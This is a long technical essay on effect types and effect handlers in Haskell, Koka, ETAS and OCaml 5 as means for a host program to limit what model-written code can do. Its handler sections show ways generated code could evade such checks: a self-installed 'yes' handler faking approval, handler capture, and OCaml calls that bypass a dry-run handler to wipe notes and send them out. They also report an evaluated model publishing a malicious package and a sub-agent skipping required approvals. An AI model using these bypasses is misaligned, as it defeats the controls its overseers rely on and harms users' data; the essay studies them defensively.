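The function `inject` places a computation with a short list of effects into a context with a longer one. Without `inject` and the type signature, the compiler would infer `Eff '[FileSystem, IOE] () -> IO ()`, and generated code could perform any IO. Leaving Koka's effect row open causes much the same problem. With the signature, a program that tries raw IO fails to compile, with a library error that there is no handler for `IOE`.

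Bluefin, by Tom Ellis, builds on effectful's design but represents each effect as a value, called a handle, that a function must receive as an argument. A function that does raw IO must take an argument of type `IOE e`. The host program gets this handle from `runEff` and can build a narrower handle from it and pass only that one to the generated code. A handle is a capability in the sense of Odersky and colleagues. The `e` is a tag that ties the handle to its handler. The compiler rejects a program that tries to return the handle and use it later, by the same reasoning that keeps a mutable cell inside Koka's `run`.

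In each form, the notes program's type refers to files and would also show any use of raw IO. `Files` here is a handle written for the task.

| Form | Type of the notes program | What raw IO would add |
|---|---|---|
| Plain IO | `IO ()` | nothing |
| Restricted monad | `RIO ()` | a type error, as RIO doesn't offer it |
| mtl style | `MonadFiles m => m ()` | `MonadIO m` |
| effectful | `FileSystem :> es => Eff es ()` | `IOE :> es` |
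| Bluefin | `e <: es => Files e -> Eff es ()` | an argument of type `IOE e` |

The entries can still be broad. According to Hackage's *Effectful.FileSystem* page, effectful's `FileSystem` effect also covers deleting whole directory trees, creating links and changing permissions, on any path. For the notes task, it would be better to define a new effect with two operations and check the path in its handler, as RIO does.

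The list is also reliable only if the library implements its effects correctly. effectful's `Prim` effect is meant for low-level mutable memory. According to the change log in Stackage's *effectful*, a release in October 2022 stopped `Prim` from allowing arbitrary IO. Before that, code with `Prim` in its list could run any IO, even without `IOE`. The release of August 24, 2026 fixed a bug that could make a program read memory out of bounds.

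Some functions deliberately bypass the list of effects. effectful implements its file operations with `unsafeEff_`, which turns an IO action into an `Eff` action without requiring `IOE`, and provides it for users who write their own effects. Hackage's *Effectful.Dispatch.Static.Unsafe* documents another function that can put arbitrary IO into a computation whose type shows none. A host program must therefore control both the generated code's type and which modules the code imports.

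### Compared with Koka

Koka and Haskell both infer effects, but in Haskell the programmer also has to write effectful code differently. Koka's `map` accepts a function with or without side effects. Haskell's `map` doesn't run the actions that the function returns, so code with effects needs a second function, `mapM`. A model can add a line of logging to a Koka version of `shorten` without changing the code that calls it. To do the same in Haskell, it must change the type of `shorten`, rewrite its body as a sequence of actions, and replace `let` with `<-` wherever the program calls it.

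Type inference is also less reliable. According to Hackage, GHC can usually infer Bluefin's signatures, but the manual recommends turning off two compiler rules to improve inference and says that handlers often need handwritten signatures. effectful has an optional compiler plugin that helps when the types don't determine which effect a call refers to. One participant in *Why use an effect system?* objects to "lots of wrangling typeclass inference" in such libraries. These problems matter somewhat less when the types are used to limit generated code, because the host program supplies the signature that sets the limit, but the model writing the code will still have to deal with the error messages.

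Effects combine in effectful in nearly the same way as in Koka. A program can use two functions with the constraints `FileSystem :> es` and `Log :> es`, and it then has both constraints, in any order. Order does matter when the effects are written as an explicit list, because `'[FileSystem, Log]` and `'[Log, FileSystem]` are different types and a program needs `inject` to convert between them. Koka treats rows that differ only in order as equal.

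Koka's effect rows can rule out exceptions and nontermination, which Haskell's effect lists cannot do. The effectful library has an effect for errors, but any `Eff` computation can also throw ordinary exceptions, whatever effects it lists.

Haskell can keep local state out of a function's type, as Koka does, but the programmer has to do it explicitly. The Bluefin manual has a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10 in a mutable variable. If the function is written in `IO`, its type is `IO Int`, even though code outside the function can't access the variable. If the programmer instead uses `ST`, Haskell's separate monad for local state, and wraps the code in `runST`, the type becomes `Int`.

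Haskell programmers disagree about whether listing effects in types is worth the trouble. The most persistent sceptic in the forum thread *Why use an effect system?*, who had worked on a project of about 150,000 lines that used an effect library (not effectful), objects that such a library spreads through all the code and makes parts of it hard to reuse elsewhere. In an older codebase of the same general kind, almost nobody removed an effect from a list, and the program ran every handler at the top. Defenders reply that effectful and Bluefin are thin wrappers, so a program can always get back to IO. A contributor to another thread, *The issues with effect systems*, mainly values knowing what parts of a program can't do.

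Most of the difficulties the sceptic raises come from converting a large application, which a host program doesn't have to do. It can stay in IO and require `Eff` only for the task it hands to the model, which then has to write the longer types. Existing libraries still need wrapping, since most offer their functions in plain IO. The effectful documentation describes three ways to do this. One, described there as the best and sometimes the hardest, is to design a new effect with a few high-level operations. Another is to wrap each of the library's functions under a new label, which takes work in proportion to the library's size. The easiest is to call the library through `liftIO`, but that puts `IOE` in the effect list, so the type no longer limits what generated code can do.

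## Effect handlers: deciding what each request does

The types in Koka and Haskell can limit a program to using files, but they don't limit which files it uses. In the Haskell version of the notes program, the function `pathOK` checked each file name during the run. Effect handlers are a general way to write such checks. The host program can also replace a handler with a stricter one, or with a simulation, without changing the model's code.

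### Operations and handlers

In the early 2000s, Gordon Plotkin and John Power proposed describing a side effect by the *operations* that cause it and the equations those operations satisfy. Mutable memory, for instance, has the operations `get` and `set`, and one of its equations is that a `get` directly after a `set` returns the value just stored. Catching exceptions didn't fit this scheme, because it responds to an effect rather than causing one. In *Handling Algebraic Effects*, Plotkin and Pretnar (2013) treated catching an exception as giving the operation `raise` a new meaning, and extended this approach to every other effect that operations and equations can describe.

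The notes task needs two operations. The code below follows the notation of Leijen's 2016 report on handlers, except that one handler may answer operations of several effects:

```
effect load { load(name : string) : string }
effect save { save(name : string, text : string) : () }

fun summarize() {
  val text  = load("notes.txt")
  val short = shorten(text)
  save("summary.txt", short)
}
```

The function `summarize` has the row `<load,save>`. It contains no code that reads or writes a file, so it needs a handler, such as this one for the real disk:

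```
val disk = handler {
  return x         -> x
  load(name)       -> resume(read-text-file(path(name)))
  save(name, text) -> resume(write-text-file(path(name), text))
}
```

The call `disk(summarize)` runs as follows:

1. The program performs `load("notes.txt")` and pauses. The paused rest of the program is the *resumption*. It starts at the assignment to `text` and has a gap where the answer will go.
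2. The runtime searches outward from the paused line for the nearest handler with a clause for `load`. It finds `disk` and runs that clause, with `name` set to "notes.txt" and `resume` set to the resumption.
3. The clause reads the file and passes the contents to `resume`. The program restarts as if `load` were an ordinary function that had just returned the text.
4. `shorten` runs. It performs no operations, so no handler takes part.
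5. The program performs `save` and pauses again. The clause writes the file and resumes the program with `()`, the empty result.
6. The program finishes, and the `return` clause receives its result.

A clause can also leave out the call to `resume`. The program then does not continue past its request, and the clause's value becomes the result of the whole handled block. Exceptions always work this way. In Plotkin and Power's scheme, `raise` has no possible outcome, so a handler has nothing to resume the program with.

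The clause can also perform `save` again. A clause runs outside its own handler, so the new request goes to the next handler out. Any operation the handler has no clause for goes there too. *No value restriction is needed for algebraic effects and handlers* (2016) calls such handlers "forwarding", because unhandled operations move outward until a handler answers them or they reach the top level.

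One rule covers all of this:

```
handle E[op(v)] with h   -->   h's clause for op, where
                                 the parameter is v
                                 resume = fn(y) handle E[y] with h
```

`E` is the code between the handler and the request, and it must not contain a nearer handler for `op`. `E[y]` is the same code with the answer `y` in place of the request.

### How long a handler lasts, and how often it resumes

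The last line of the rule puts `h` back around the resumed program, so `h` handles later requests too. This makes `h` a *deep* handler. For a *shallow* handler, the line would be `resume = fn(y) E[y]`, and the handler would handle only one request.

The textbook chapter *Effect handlers for user-defined effects* shows the difference between deep and shallow handlers with a function that adds up numbers written as text. When the function reaches a string that isn't a number, it performs an operation, and the handler supplies 0. Given "1", "xxx", "2" and "yyy", the function returns 3 under a deep handler. Under a shallow handler, it continues past "xxx" but stops at "yyy" with an unhandled effect.

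A shallow handler would leave a serious gap in a safety policy, because a program could save a harmless file and then overwrite notes.txt, and the handler would check only the first save. *Soundly Handling Linearity* (2023) notes that programmers typically combine shallow handlers with recursive functions, which can put the handler back after each request. A deep handler is safer for a policy because programmers don't have to remember to do this.

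Languages also differ in how often a handler may resume the same paused program. OCaml allows one resumption and raises an exception on a second attempt, while Koka allows any number. Leijen uses repeated resumption to explore alternatives. A program performs `flip` to get true or false, and the handler resumes it once with each value and collects the results. A program that performs `flip` twice produces four results.

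Resuming more than once is useful for search but dangerous around real side effects. If a handler resumes twice from a point before a `send`, the program sends two messages, and as the chapter *Algebraic effects* points out, a program can't roll back effects on the outside world. Even for mutable memory, the outcome depends on how the handlers are nested. Leijen gives an example of a program that flips a coin and then adds 1 to a counter. If the counter's handler is on the outside, the runs for heads and tails share one counter, which ends at 2. If it is on the inside, each run has its own counter, which ends at 1.

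Dropping a resumption can also leave a file or connection open, because the code that would have closed it never runs. OCaml's `discontinue` function resumes the paused program with an exception so that it can clean up.

### What handling does to the effect row

In the notation used earlier for Koka's rules, the rule for handlers is:

```
handle   if    e : t1 | r
         and   h answers the operations H, and its clauses have the effects s
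         then  handle e with h : t2 | (r - H) + s
```

The handled operations leave the row, and the handler's own effects enter it. The type changes from `t1` to `t2` if the `return` clause transforms the result. For `disk(summarize)`, `r` is `<load,save>`, `H` contains both operations, and `s` is `<exn,fsys>`, because the clauses call the real file functions. The resulting row is `<exn,fsys>`, the same as in the version that called those functions directly. So a handler can't hide a real effect. If a handler writes to the disk, `fsys` is in its own row and therefore in the row of the whole expression.

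The same rule explains how Koka's `try` removes one `exn` from a row. Leijen defines a similar function as a handler. Its clause for `raise` calls a supplied function to deal with the exception and never resumes. The clause runs outside the handler, so any effects of the supplied function stay in the row.

### Four policies for a write request

A host program could put any of these four handlers around `summarize`. In `ask`, the trusted function `confirm`, which has the label `ui`, shows a person the file name and the new text. In `dry-run`, `files` is an in-memory table of file names and contents that the handler passes along with every answer.

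```
val refuse = handler {
  return x         -> Just(x)
  save(name, text) -> Nothing
}

val log = handler {
  return x         -> x
  save(name, text) -> { println("save " + name); save(name, text); resume(()) }
}

val ask = handler {
  return x         -> Just(x)
  save(name, text) -> if (confirm(name, text))
                      then { save(name, text); resume(()) }
                      else Nothing
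}

val dry-run = handler(files) {
  return x         -> (x, files)
  load(name)       -> resume(files, lookup(files, name))
  save(name, text) -> resume(insert(files, name, text), ())
}
```

| Handler | Row of the handled program | Settled before the run | Decided during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refuse` | `<load>` | No write request gets past the handler | Whether the program reaches a write, and so ends early |
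| `log` | `<load,save,console>` | The handler prints each file name before it passes the request on | Nothing, since every request goes ahead |
| `ask` | `<load,save,ui>` | Each write needs a yes from `confirm` | The person's answer to each request |
| `dry-run` | `<exn>` | No read or write reaches the disk | Which files in the table change |

The third column mixes two kinds of assurance. For `refuse` and `dry-run`, the compiler verifies the entry, because `save` is gone from the effect row. For `log` and `ask`, the effect row still contains `save`, and would even if `ask` ignored the person's answer. Someone therefore has to check the few lines of code in those handlers, which is much less work than reading every program a model writes.

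As written, `refuse` also stops the good version of the notes program. A practical version would pass on requests to save summary.txt and refuse the rest. Plotkin and Pretnar have a handler of this kind for a calculus of communicating processes. It blocks all actions with a given name and lets the others through. They also imitate Unix's null device, which discards whatever a program writes to it, with a handler that ignores the request and resumes the program. A filter in Effekt's *Effects and handlers* treats unwanted values in the same way. Refusing a write this way has the same drawback as the silent refusals in the Haskell version.

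Handlers can also be nested, and the order matters. With `log` inside `ask`, the record includes requests that the person turned down, while with `log` outside, it includes only the approved ones. Wang (2025, *Composable Effect Handling for Programming LLM-integrated Scripts*) nests handlers like this in Python and runs the same script with either live model calls or recorded replies. However, Wang's aims are modularity and speed, and nothing in Python stops a script from opening a file directly.

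The `ask` handler improves on the usual approval prompt because it has the actual file name and the full new text, and could show how the file would change. *Governance by Construction for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes a system that asks for approval earlier. It scans newly generated code for calls to sensitive tools and, if it finds one, pauses until a person or an automatic rule approves. At that point, a file name might still be a variable whose value hasn't been computed. The drawback of `ask` is that it interrupts a program partway through, when some of its effects may already have happened.

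The person may also take hours to reply. Leijen shows that a handler can store the resumption as a callback and return control to the surrounding system, which runs the callback when the input arrives. The host program can do other work in the meantime, but the person may still not read the prompt carefully.

For the notes task, `dry-run` is probably the best of the four. The host program loads notes.txt into the table, runs the generated program, checks that only summary.txt has changed, and then writes that change to the disk. Plotkin and Pretnar use the same design to undo changes to memory. Their handler collects the changes in a parameter and commits them only if the computation finishes without an exception. `dry-run` also deals with the program that misbehaves only on the first of the month. If a program runs in isolation and then again for real, the second run can differ from the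 first. With `dry-run`, the program runs once, and the host program writes the same changes it checked.

A simulation has to behave like the real system. If a program saves a file and loads it again, it should get the new text. This is the equation about `get` and `set` applied to files. `dry-run` satisfies it, but a handler that discards writes doesn't. Plotkin and Pretnar call a handler correct only if it respects the equations of its effect. They still allow programmers to write incorrect handlers, partly because correctness can be undecidable. Their account has no equations for input and output, so it doesn't help with simulating a network. A dry run of `send` would have to make up the server's reply.

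Tan and colleagues cite two incidents that show why simulations should be part of the program's structure. A user of the coding assistant aider wanted to see a patch without applying it, but the option that showed changes also modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch. The second, much worse incident occurred in a security evaluation that Anthropic reported. The instructions to Claude Mythos 5 described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package to Python's public package index, which affected outside users. If a handler provides the simulation, a compiler can check that `net` is absent from the simulated run's row. This helps only if the program has no other way to reach the network.

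### Generated code with its own handlers

Generated code can contain handlers too. A model might wrap part of its program in a handler for `save`, and that handler's clause would run before any clause in the host program. This gives the generated code no new access to the disk. If the clause performs `save`, the request goes outward to the host program's handler, and if it calls a real file function, `fsys` is added to the effect row, which violates the bound.

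The danger is to trusted code that runs inside the model's handler. Suppose the host program offers a library function that asks for approval through an operation, and the model calls it like this:

```
fun careful-save(name, text) {                         // trusted library
  if (approve(name, text)) then save(name, text) else ()
}

val yes = handler { approve(name, text) -> resume(True) }   // model's code
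yes({ careful-save("notes.txt", "") })
```

The library function receives `True` and empties the user's notes without anyone being asked. The effect row even looks better, because it no longer includes `approve`. Plotkin and Pretnar give a harmless version of this handler as an example. It imitates the Unix command `yes`, which people use to confirm a long series of prompts automatically.

The `ask` handler doesn't have this weakness because its clause calls `confirm` from outside the generated program, where the model's handlers can't intercept the call. So the approval question belongs in the host program's handler, not in a library function that the generated code calls. If approval has to be an operation, the host program must keep generated code from naming it in a handler.

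A model's handler can also disrupt trusted code by misusing a resumption. For example, a library function might open a file, call a function supplied by the model, and then close the file. If the supplied function performs an operation and the model's handler never resumes, the file stays open. If the handler resumes twice, the library closes the file twice. Allowing at most one resumption prevents the double close, but closing the file when the handler never resumes requires something like OCaml's `discontinue`.

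### Requests that reach the wrong handler

When a program makes a request, the request goes to the handler that is nearest at that moment. *On the Expressive Power of User-Defined Effects* (2016) points out that this choice is dynamic, since a computation can run code received from elsewhere. As a result, a handler may answer a request meant for another handler. *Abstracting Effect Systems for Algebraic Effect Handlers* (2024) calls this accidental handling.

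Brachthäuser, Schuster and Ostermann illustrate the problem in *Effekt* with a library function, `eachLine`, that runs a block of code on every line of a file. The caller's block throws an exception when it meets an empty line, and the caller has a handler for it. If `eachLine` handled the same exception internally to detect the end of the file, it would catch the caller's exception, treat the empty line as the end of the file, and skip the remaining lines.

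The same mistake can let generated code bypass a policy. Suppose a trusted caching library has a handler that answers `save` by writing straight to the disk, and the library calls a function supplied by the model inside that handler. If the function performs `save("notes.txt", "")`, the request goes to the library's handler instead of `ask`, and the library overwrites the notes using its own disk access.

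Effect rows help only partly with this. Koka's call rule requires a function's row to match the row where it is called, which is `<save|e>` inside the library's handler. To capture the function's `save` requests, the library must therefore show in its type that it takes a function with the row `<save|e>`. To run a function with the row `e` there, the library needs a *lift coercion*, which makes the function's requests skip one handler. The call rule thus makes the capture visible in the library's type, but the compiler can't check whether anyone wanted it.

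Other designs tie each request to a particular handler. In the language Effekt, a request goes to the handler that most closely surrounds it in the program's text. The exception from the empty line therefore goes to the caller, wherever `eachLine` runs the block. In *Tracking Captured Variables in Types* (2021), a handler introduces a capability, a variable through which code makes requests, so the variable determines which handler receives them. Bluefin's handles work much the same way. This design seems better for generated code, because the host program can pass it a capability that leads to `ask`, and a library's handler can't accidentally intercept the requests.

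### Requests that vanish from the type

The typing rule removes handled operations from the row. This is right if the row only has to limit real effects, but it loses information about which operations the code attempted. Suppose a model writes a code reviewer that may read files but must not try to change them. If the reviewer performs `save` inside its own handler that discards the request, its row is `<load>`, the same as if it had never performed `save`.

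The loss matters more for rules about order. Suppose a program must ask a person before it saves anything, but it saves first and asks afterwards. If a developer tests it under a dry-run handler, a check on the row can't detect the fault, because the handler has removed `save`. Without that handler, the row contains both operations but not their order. Either way, the developer could deploy the faulty program.

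Tan and colleagues designed ETAS, a language for agent programs, to solve this problem. Its compiler keeps two records for each piece of code. One is the row of *escaping effects*, meaning the operations that no handler inside the code has answered. The other is a *request summary*, which describes the possible sequences of requests and keeps the handled ones. The full judgment is Γ ⊢ e : τ ! ε ▷ A, where ε is the row and A is the summary. The main rules, slightly simplified, are:

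| Code | Escaping effects | Request summary |
|---|---|---|
| perform `op` | {op} | op |
| `e1`, then `e2` | ε1 ∪ ε2 | A1 ; A2 |
| `e1` or `e2`, depending on a condition | ε1 ∪ ε2 | A1 ⊔ A2 |
| handle `e` with `h` | (ε \ H) ∪ εh | pref(A ∥ Ah*) |

In a summary, `;` means "followed by" and `⊔` means "or". In the last row, Ah* stands for the requests of the handler's clauses, which may run any number of times. The symbol ∥ interleaves them with the program's own requests in every possible way, keeping the order on each side. `pref` adds every shorter beginning of each sequence, because a clause may stop the program early. Handling an operation removes it from the effect row, but it always stays in the summary.

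### Rules about order in ETAS

In ETAS, a function can have a contract that limits its requests. For the notes task, one could write:

```
spec ReadOnly   = +Files.load;
spec AskedFirst = Person.ask >> Files.save;

flow publish(text: string) -> unit
  ![Person.ask, Files.save] ~ AskedFirst {
    if perform Person.ask(text) {
      perform Files.save("summary.txt", text);
    }
  }
```

The brackets after `!` contain the escaping effects, and the name after `~` is the contract. A contract allows only the operations it names. `ReadOnly` allows `load`. `AskedFirst` allows `ask` and `save` but requires an `ask` before the first `save`. The summary of `publish` is ask ; (1 ⊔ save), where 1 means no request.

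To check a contract, the compiler turns it into a *monitor*, a small machine that reads requests one at a time. The monitor for `AskedFirst` has three states. From the start, an `ask` leads to a state in which everything the contract names is allowed, and a `save` leads to a rejecting state with no way out. The compiler runs every sequence in the summary through the monitor, with one of three outcomes:

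- No sequence is rejected. The contract holds, and the program needs no check while it runs. `publish` is such a case.
- Every sequence is rejected, for instance because the program always saves before it asks. The compiler refuses the program.
- Some sequences pass and others fail, for instance because one branch asks first and the other saves first. The compiler accepts the program but keeps the monitor, which stops the run at the first request that breaks the contract.

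The monitor checks a request before the runtime looks for a handler, so a `save` under a dry-run handler counts like any other. Contracts also cover delegated work, because a function's summary includes the requests of the functions it calls. Tan and colleagues cite a bug report about the coding agent Goose in which a parent session required approval for certain tools, but a child agent started in automatic mode and ran them without asking.

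An order rule in ETAS checks the order of requests, not their answers, so a program can satisfy its contract without anyone having agreed to what it does. Without the `if`, `publish` would ask and then save regardless of the answer, and it would still satisfy `AskedFirst`. A single `ask` also permits any number of later saves. The `yes` handler from earlier would still work under these rules, because an `ask` answered locally counts as an `ask`.

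ETAS leaves this to the host, the trusted system that carries out requests no handler has answered. The host first checks that the operation is in the permitted row, then calls a function named `grant` with the actual arguments and the run's history. This function can check the file path and whether the person agreed to this particular change. The history records whether a local handler or the host answered each request, so `grant` could be written to ignore approvals from a handler like `yes`.

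### The theorems and their assumption

Tan and colleagues prove seven results about a small core of the language. Apart from the usual ones about type safety, the main results are:

- *Effects and requests.* In any finite run, the requests so far are the beginning of some sequence in the summary, and every effect that the host carries out is in the row of escaping effects.
- *Contracts.* The requests in any finite run satisfy the contract, whether the compiler proved it in advance or the monitor enforces it. If the compiler proved it, removing the monitor makes no difference to successful runs.
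- *Handlers.* Every handled operation leaves a lasting record of its request, and installing a handler can't make the host carry out an effect without the usual checks.

The result about handlers confirms, for ETAS, that generated code can't gain access by handling its own requests.

All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every action on the outside world goes through an operation that the host checks, and that the host's own functions have no unreported effects. ETAS assumes this, the second of the five premises, without proof. If a tool had an undeclared effect, like the image tool in the Codex example, the theorems would not apply, though they would still be true.

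The compiler's analysis also differs from the one in the proofs. In the formal rule for handlers, `pref` always includes the empty sequence, which every contract accepts, so the formal check can never reject a handled block outright. At most, it keeps a monitor. More usefully, the compiler rejects a forbidden write in such a block if the write is certain to happen.

### Tests of the compiler

Tan and colleagues wrote a coding agent called Nomo in ETAS and tested the part that decides which files to read or search, about 1,400 lines of code. They ran 10 fixed scenarios in which local handlers answered a total of 19 requests in place of the model and the tools. Four scenarios finished normally and six ended in a refusal, as intended, and all 10 produced the expected request histories.

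They also gave the compiler six small test programs, or fixtures. It accepted the two valid ones, a program that asks before it writes and the same program under a dry-run handler. It rejected the four faulty ones:

- a write without a request for approval
- a write before the request for approval
- a locally handled write under a read-only contract
- an unhandled write that was missing from the declared row

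A separate Python model of the monitors gave the same result as a direct check of the rules in all 419,712 comparisons. These paired each of 384 contracts with every sequence of up to six requests over three operations.

These results are good evidence that the compiler and the monitors work as intended, but they don't show whether either would stop hostile code, because no model in these tests tried to get around a contract. The paper describes the fixtures as compiler checks, not runs with a model.

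ETAS came closer to testing model-written code in a self-improvement experiment where two agents revised their own programs over five rounds while the contracts stayed fixed. One agent's accuracy on 256 finance questions rose from 69.9% to 78.9%, so the contracts left room for useful changes. The published results include accuracy and code size, but not how many revisions the compiler rejected or whether any attempted a forbidden effect.

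## OCaml 5: handlers without effect types

The theorems about ETAS assume that every action on the outside world goes through an operation. OCaml 5 shows how much handlers can do without that guarantee. OCaml, a functional language long used in industry, added effect handlers in version 5, but its types do not record effects, and its standard functions for files and sockets do not perform operations.

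### The notes program in OCaml

An OCaml programmer declares operations by adding cases to a built-in type, `Effect.t`. The notes task needs two:

```
type _ Effect.t +=
  | Load : string -> string Effect.t
  | Save : string * string -> unit Effect.t

let load name      = perform (Load name)
let save name text = perform (Save (name, text))

let summarize () =
  let text = load "notes.txt" in
  save "summary.txt" (shorten text)
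```

The second line declares that a `Load` request carries a file name and expects a string in reply. The function `perform` makes the request. A handler is a `match` or `try` expression with `effect` cases, so the dry-run handler from the previous section becomes:

```
let dry_run task files =
  match task () with
  | () -> files
  | effect (Load name), k -> continue k (Hashtbl.find files name)
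  | effect (Save (name, text)), k ->
      Hashtbl.replace files name text;
      continue k ()
```

As before, the host program has already copied notes.txt into the table `files`. `k` is the resumption, which OCaml programmers call a continuation, and `continue k v` resumes the program with the answer `v`. OCaml 5.3 introduced this syntax, which creates deep handlers. OCaml 5.0 offered handlers only through library functions, and the *Language extensions* chapter of its manual described them as experimental.

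The current edition of OCaml's *Language extensions* gives several reasons for OCaml's limit of one resumption per request. Concurrent programs almost never need more, single-use continuations take less work because the runtime doesn't have to copy the stack, and a program that resumed twice could misuse an open file or socket. OCaml doesn't check that a handler resumes at least once. A programmer can attach clean-up code that runs when the garbage collector finds an abandoned continuation, but this takes much more work at run time than capturing the continuation, so the manual advises against relying on it.

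`summarize` has type `unit -> unit`, so it takes no input and returns no useful value. Since the type doesn't mention `Load` or `Save`, the compiler can't check whether anything handles them. If the host program calls `summarize ()` without a handler, the code still compiles, but the first `perform` raises the exception `Effect.Unhandled`. In Koka, the same mistake is a type error.

When generated code performs an effect that has no handler, OCaml 5 raises an exception, and the requested operation changes nothing on the disk. There are worse ways to fail when the goal is to limit generated code, but the exception comes in the middle of a run, possibly after other effects, and the generated code can catch it and try something else.

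### Why the designers left effects unchecked

*Retrofitting Effect Handlers onto OCaml* (Sivaramakrishnan, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) describes the design. Handlers were mainly meant to let OCaml programs such as web servers handle many connections at once without being written in a monadic style. Large codebases had used OCaml for 25 years, so existing programs had to keep working and lose little speed. In the paper's benchmarks, programs that didn't use handlers ran 1% slower on average.

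OCaml 5's designers didn't try to guarantee that every effect has a handler. A type system that does this and also works with OCaml's polymorphism and modules was still a research problem, and they left it for future work. That was a reasonable choice for concurrency, where a missing handler is a bug that tends to appear as soon as the code runs. Limiting what code can do would have required changing the type of every existing function that touches a file, along with the types of its callers.

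OCaml programmers disagree about who effect handlers are for. One participant in *Effect composability*, a thread on OCaml's forum, describes them as an "unsafe, limited" form of control meant for people who write concurrency libraries. Another replies that handlers now have their own syntax and that anyone should be able to use them.

### Calls that bypass the handler

Suppose the model returns this version of the notes program:

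```
let summarize () =
  let text = load "notes.txt" in
  save "summary.txt" (shorten text);
  send address text;
  ignore (open_out "notes.txt")
```

`send` is an ordinary function that uses OCaml's sockets. `open_out` is the standard function that opens a file for writing, and if the file already exists, it empties it. The host program runs this version under `dry_run`:

| Call | Operation | What the handler does | Effect outside the program |
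|---|---|---|---|
| `load "notes.txt"` | `Load` | answers from the table | none |
| `save "summary.txt" ...` | `Save` | changes the table | none |
| `send address text` | none | nothing | the notes go to the address |
| `open_out "notes.txt"` | none | nothing | the real notes.txt is empty |

After the run, the host program compares the table with the original, finds that only summary.txt has changed, and writes that change to the disk. The run passes this check even though the user has lost the notes and a stranger has a copy. Type checking doesn't catch the problem either, because the good and bad versions both have type `unit -> unit`.

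Koka's handlers have the same limitation, so a handler for `load` and `save` can't intercept a direct call to `read-text-file`. But the effect row records the call, so Koka's type checker, unlike OCaml's, catches code that bypasses the handlers.

A scheduler in OCaml's manual unintentionally shows that a handler doesn't control everything a task does. The scheduler handles starting a task, pausing a task and exchanging a message. One of its tasks opens a file named secret.txt with `open_out`. The scheduler can pause this task when it tries to exchange a message, but can't control whether the task opens the file.

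An example from Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues shows how much handlers depend on the programmer's cooperation. They define an operation, `In_line`, for reading a line of input. Their first handler calls the standard function `input_line`, which holds up every other thread until the line arrives. They then rewrite the handler to let other threads run in the meantime, and the programs that perform `In_line` need no changes. But a program that calls `input_line` directly still holds up every other thread. Likewise, a safety policy enforced by a handler doesn't apply to code that bypasses the handler.

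### Offering only functions that perform operations

The host program can close the gap by controlling which functions the generated code can name. OCaml's module system is good for this. Each module can have an interface file that lists what it offers, and the compiler rejects any use of something that isn't listed. For the notes task, the interface could be:

```
(* task.mli *)
val load    : string -> string
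val save    : string -> string -> unit
val shorten : string -> string
```

The host program compiles the generated code against this module instead of the standard library. The bad version then fails with an error such as `Unbound value "open_out"`. Every function the code can call now either is pure or performs an operation, so every side effect it requests goes to a handler. The restricted monad in the Haskell section worked similarly, by exporting only safe actions. In OCaml, though, the assurance comes entirely from the list of names the module exports, since the types of `load` and `shorten` look alike.

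Someone has to draw up that list carefully. A model can't write much without functions for text, lists and arithmetic, so the host program must put these back, but some library modules mix them with functions that have side effects. `Printf`, for example, contains both `sprintf`, which only builds a string, and `printf`, which prints one. The generated code also must not use `Obj.magic`, which overrides the type checker, or declare its own calls into C.

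*OCaml's module language is the perfect fit for agentic programming* (Madhavapeddy, 2026) recommends writing all the module interfaces first and then having a coding agent fill in one module at a time. In its example, an agent writes an account book that uses a `Money` module. If the code refers to `Money.zero`, which the interface lacks, compilation stops with an "Unbound value" error. If the code treats money as a plain integer, it gets a type error, because the interface hides how `Money` represents amounts.

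This method organizes code, but it isn't a security measure, for two reasons. First, the agent may propose adding the missing function to the interface, which would defeat the purpose if the interface were meant to limit what the code can do. Second, the standard library stays available. The example's `Money` module calls `Printf.sprintf`, which appears in none of the project's interfaces. It could also call `open_out` to open a file for writing, without any change to its own interface.

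In another forum thread, *What's the status of typed effects?*, one participant describes a more ambitious idea, a copy of the standard library in which every side effect is an operation. A program could then supply its own handler for printing. The participant thinks this is probably impractical, but a reply points out that the Picos library already does most of this for OCaml's `Unix` module. A host program would need to replace only the functions that its tasks use.

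### Eio and resources passed as arguments

Eio, an input and output library built on OCaml 5's handlers, takes a different approach. A function must receive each resource it uses as an argument. The program starts with `Eio_main.run`, which supplies a value, `env`, that contains the network, the clock and two starting points for files. One of these, `fs`, gives access to the whole file system, while `cwd` gives access only to files below the current folder. With Eio, the notes program could be:

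```
let summarize dir =
  let text = Eio.Path.load (dir / "notes.txt") in
  Eio.Path.save ~create:(`Exclusive 0o600)
    (dir / "summary.txt") (shorten text)
```

If the host program passes `cwd` as `dir`, the function can't use Eio to leave the folder. Eio's README shows that trying to do so with `..`, an absolute path or a symbolic link raises a "permission denied" exception at run time. The function receives no network, so it can't use Eio to send anything. The host program can also give limited access to a resource, such as a function that connects to one fixed address. Eio provides simulated networks for dry runs.

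These arguments make programs easier to audit. To find out whether a large program changes files, a reader can follow `env` from the start and skip any code that never receives file access. Eio uses a similar method to ensure that files get closed. Every function that opens a file requires a *switch*, a value that closes the files attached to it when it ends.

Eio itself therefore has complete coverage, but OCaml doesn't, because, as Eio's README says, "code can ignore Eio and use the non-capability APIs directly." A reply defending the design in the forum thread *Eio 0.1* says that Eio's guarantees assume programmers follow reasonable rules "even if they're not enforced". Its example is `open_in`, the standard function for reading files, which gets access to the file system without being given a capability. `Eio_main.run` does too, so a host program would have to withhold both from generated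 code.

A critic in *Eio 0.1* objects that passing resources as arguments puts a major burden on programmers and is mainly useful in a language designed for it, which nobody plans to turn OCaml into. The burden probably matters less when a model writes the extra arguments. The point about language design is harder to answer, because the convention can't restrain code that doesn't follow it.

The operating system can restrict such code. On FreeBSD, a program can enter a mode called Capsicum, in which the system refuses any access that doesn't go through a resource the program already holds. In Eio's example, a program in this mode can still write to its own folder but can't read the system's password file with the standard library. An OCaml library called restricted also limits which system operations and parts of the file system a program can access. Schmitt (2026) lists its version 1.2.0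 among the late January announcements in *OCaml Weekly News*.

### A checker for unhandled effects

In 2026 a programmer announced *Unhandled* on OCaml's forum, describing it as "a static checker for unhandled effects in OCaml 5, and a negative result". Someone replied that they welcomed being able to analyze OCaml code this way, "even if this particular use didn't find anything".

The reply also suggests that there may be little to find, because unhandled effects with Eio mostly occur in unit tests, when someone forgets to start the event loop, and the error appears immediately. The person replying is more worried about C code that calls back into OCaml, because an operation can't pass through a C function to reach its handler. Another use would be to check that code written for Lwt, an older concurrency library, never performs an Eio operation, since doing so can make a program hang even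 when a handler exists.

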